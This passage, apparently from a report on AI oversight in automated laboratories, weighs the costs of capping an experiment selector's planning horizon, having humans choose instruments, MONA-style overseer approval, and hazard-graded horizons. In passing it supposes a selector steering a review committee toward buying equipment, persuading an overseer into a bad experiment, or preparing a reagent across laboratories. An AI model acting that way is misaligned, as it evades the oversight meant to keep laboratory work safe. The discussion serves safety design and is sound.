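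A commercial automated laboratory that sells experiments is less able to absorb the cost. It must either pass the $10,000 on to customers or accept a lower profit, and a competitor without a cap can charge less. Its customers might never notice the safety benefit, which goes mostly to other people. This is a small version of the problem that Anthropic describes. Requiring every supplier to use a cap would remove the disadvantage.

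Drug and materials companies may care much more about delay. A patent normally lasts 20 years from filing, so if a company has already filed, any delay in starting sales shortens the period in which it has the market to itself. A company with its own engineers may be less likely to miss a useful instrument, because they can build what the selector would leave out. Drug companies also have to wait for regulators and ethics committees to review trials on people, and these reviews limit what a company may do next, however far ahead its software plans.

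Public funders could pay for a cap by making it a condition of a grant and adding 10% to the budget for experiments, so that no laboratory would lose by agreeing. At present, their funding encourages more autonomy. Bisht and colleagues name the US Department of Energy and ARIA, a British research funding agency, among the bodies directing resources toward autonomous AI researchers. Funding such systems is compatible with a cap, which would still let them keep a lasting, revisable record of their beliefs throughout an investigation, as Bisht and colleagues want.

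The operator of a hazardous facility has the most direct reason to pay for a cap, because it would bear part of the loss from any accident. Suppose an accident would cost the operator $10 million and a cap costs $10,000 per campaign. The cap is worthwhile for the operator if it lowers the chance of an accident by at least 0.1 percentage points per campaign. If the public would bear nine-tenths of that loss, the cap would have to lower the chance by at least a full percentage point. Liability rules that made the operator pay for all the damage would bring the threshold back to 0.1 points.

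Work with dangerous pathogens often needs approval from a biosafety committee, which considers the proposed experiment and its precautions. A cap might make that review easier, because the committee would have fewer possible long-range purposes to consider, but it would not replace the review.

Nobody knows how much a cap would lower the chance of an accident, so it is difficult to persuade anyone to accept one. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* discusses this problem in connection with safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system's risks have been reduced to an acceptable level. Short-sighted training helps most when overseers would not notice the bad behaviour, which also makes it hard to collect evidence that the training has helped in a particular case.

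A laboratory could show an inspector that the planning horizon, k, is three rounds and that the scores contain nothing from later rounds, but it could not easily show that a selector with a longer horizon would have done something harmful. An insurer might then see no reason to lower the premium, and the laboratory would have paid for a safeguard without getting anything measurable in return.

### People choose the instruments

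A laboratory can lose less from the cap by having people decide what to build, while the selector plans only measurements with the existing equipment. This addresses the largest possible loss, because people can choose a worthwhile instrument even if its benefits would come after the selector's horizon ends. If eight people each spent an hour reviewing the equipment after every 50 experiments, the four reviews in a 200-experiment campaign would take 32 hours of staff time and cost $3,200 at $100 an hour.

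People already make many of these decisions. Bisht and colleagues point out that even in the best-known successes of AI in science, such as a proposed drug for an eye disease and millions of candidate crystal structures, researchers chose the problem, provided the data and defined success. A program can design materials for almost any property, but scientists still have to decide which property is holding the field back and consider what equipment they have to test the results.

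People also know things that the model may not. Published papers seldom record failed attempts or the small adjustments that make a method work in practice. Someone who has spent years working with an unreliable detector may judge better than the model whether to build another one.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* argues that this kind of arrangement, which keeps a person in charge, may sacrifice little value, because most of the tasks people want from AI, including finding cures for diseases, need deep expertise but rarely full autonomy. It cites a comparison with a self-driving car, which does all the driving while the passenger chooses the destination and can tell it to stop. But it expects some resistance, because people may not want the additional information and decisions.

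The disadvantage is that an instrument will never be built if nobody thinks of it. The selector might also narrow the range of instruments people think of. Bisht and colleagues worry that scientists with a powerful tool start looking for problems that suit it. They cite a study of 41.3 million research papers, which found that adopting AI reduced the range of topics scientists study by 4.63%. A review committee could similarly prefer instruments that produce neat data for the selector over ones that would answer a more important question. It would help to have somebody at the review whose job is to start from the question and ignore what the selector can use.

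This arrangement makes a safety case easier because the laboratory can give the selector a fixed menu of measurements and argue that the selector cannot build equipment or request wider access. This is close to what the Google DeepMind paper calls an inability argument, which involves showing that a system is unable to cause a particular harm. The argument establishes only that the selector is limited to the menu, so the laboratory would still need evidence that the measurements themselves are safe.

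If a review falls within the next three experiments, a selector with k = 3 might also get new equipment indirectly, by choosing measurements that make the committee more likely to buy an instrument the selector could use immediately afterwards. Holtman's treatment of the stop button suggests a remedy, which is to have the selector plan as though the equipment will stay the same, even though the committee may change it. A possible new instrument then adds nothing to any score until it arrives.

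### An overseer scores the long run

The laboratory could instead add an overseer's approval to the score, as MONA does, so that the selector can start on an instrument that takes a long time to build if the overseer sees its value. The Google DeepMind paper on MONA argues that people may be able to judge well what to approve even when a system is better at the task than they are. For example, a programmer can often see that a test covers an important case even if they wouldn't have thought to write it.

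If people scored all ten candidates for each of 200 experiments, they would make 2,000 ratings. At five minutes each and $100 an hour, the ratings would cost about $16,700, more than the 20 extra experiments. If the overseer instead spent an hour on each of 20 proposals to build something, the reviews would cost $2,000. Most of the benefit probably comes from reviewing those proposals, because a capped planner already chooses reasonably well among measurements.

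An overseer can also do much of the work beforehand. Farquhar and colleagues point out that slow sources of approval, such as prediction markets, can still provide scores for training. Their proposal also lets a system explain why its action is a good idea before the overseer scores it. That could save an expert a lot of time, but it gives the system a better chance to talk the overseer into a bad experiment.

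Each additional rating would cost little if a trained model replaced the expert, but the learned overseers in the camera experiment rarely got the agent to do its task, even on a tiny grid. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* predicts that approval will be much harder to construct for medical decisions, which involve an enormous number of possible situations. A laboratory working with living cells might have the same difficulty.

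Approval makes the safety case more complicated. Besides recalculating the score, an auditor must check who gave each rating, what they knew and whether the real outcome influenced the rating. Recording each rating and the reasons for it before the experiment begins would help. The laboratory could no longer claim that long-range considerations have no effect on the choice of experiment. It would have to make the weaker claim that they affect it only through judgements that people understood, and it would need evidence that the selector did not manipulate those people.

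### A longer horizon where the hazard is lower

A laboratory can also set k according to the danger of the work. It might use k = 1 for experiments on a dangerous pathogen, k = 3 for ordinary cell cultures and no cap for simulations on an isolated computer. If it runs ten campaigns like the one above and only one is hazardous, capping just that one costs $10,000 in extra experiments, compared with $100,000 for capping all ten. The saving is larger if the harmless campaigns are the ones that need new instruments.

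This would probably meet less resistance than a general cap. Farquhar and colleagues advise against using MONA today because present systems can do only limited harm, though in a pathogen laboratory even present systems may be able to do more. Graded safeguards are also familiar to developers. Anthropic's policy, for example, recommends stronger protections as models become capable of more serious harm.

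The savings depend on the hazard labels being right. A safety case would have to explain how the laboratory assigns them and what happens when a campaign changes direction. Research on a harmless microbe could produce a method that works equally well on a dangerous one. People who want a longer horizon would also have an incentive to describe their work as low-risk, and a more accurate model would strengthen that incentive by making longer plans more useful. Someone outside the project should therefore assign the labels.

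Domains also need real separation. A selector with a long horizon in the chemistry laboratory could prepare a reagent over eight rounds, and the pathogen laboratory could then use it in one. The pathogen laboratory's short horizon would not prevent this. If laboratories share equipment, materials or data, the safest rule is to give them all the shortest horizon that any of them requires. A large institute might find that almost all its work is connected in this way, and would then have to choose between paying for the separation and accepting the short horizon throughout.
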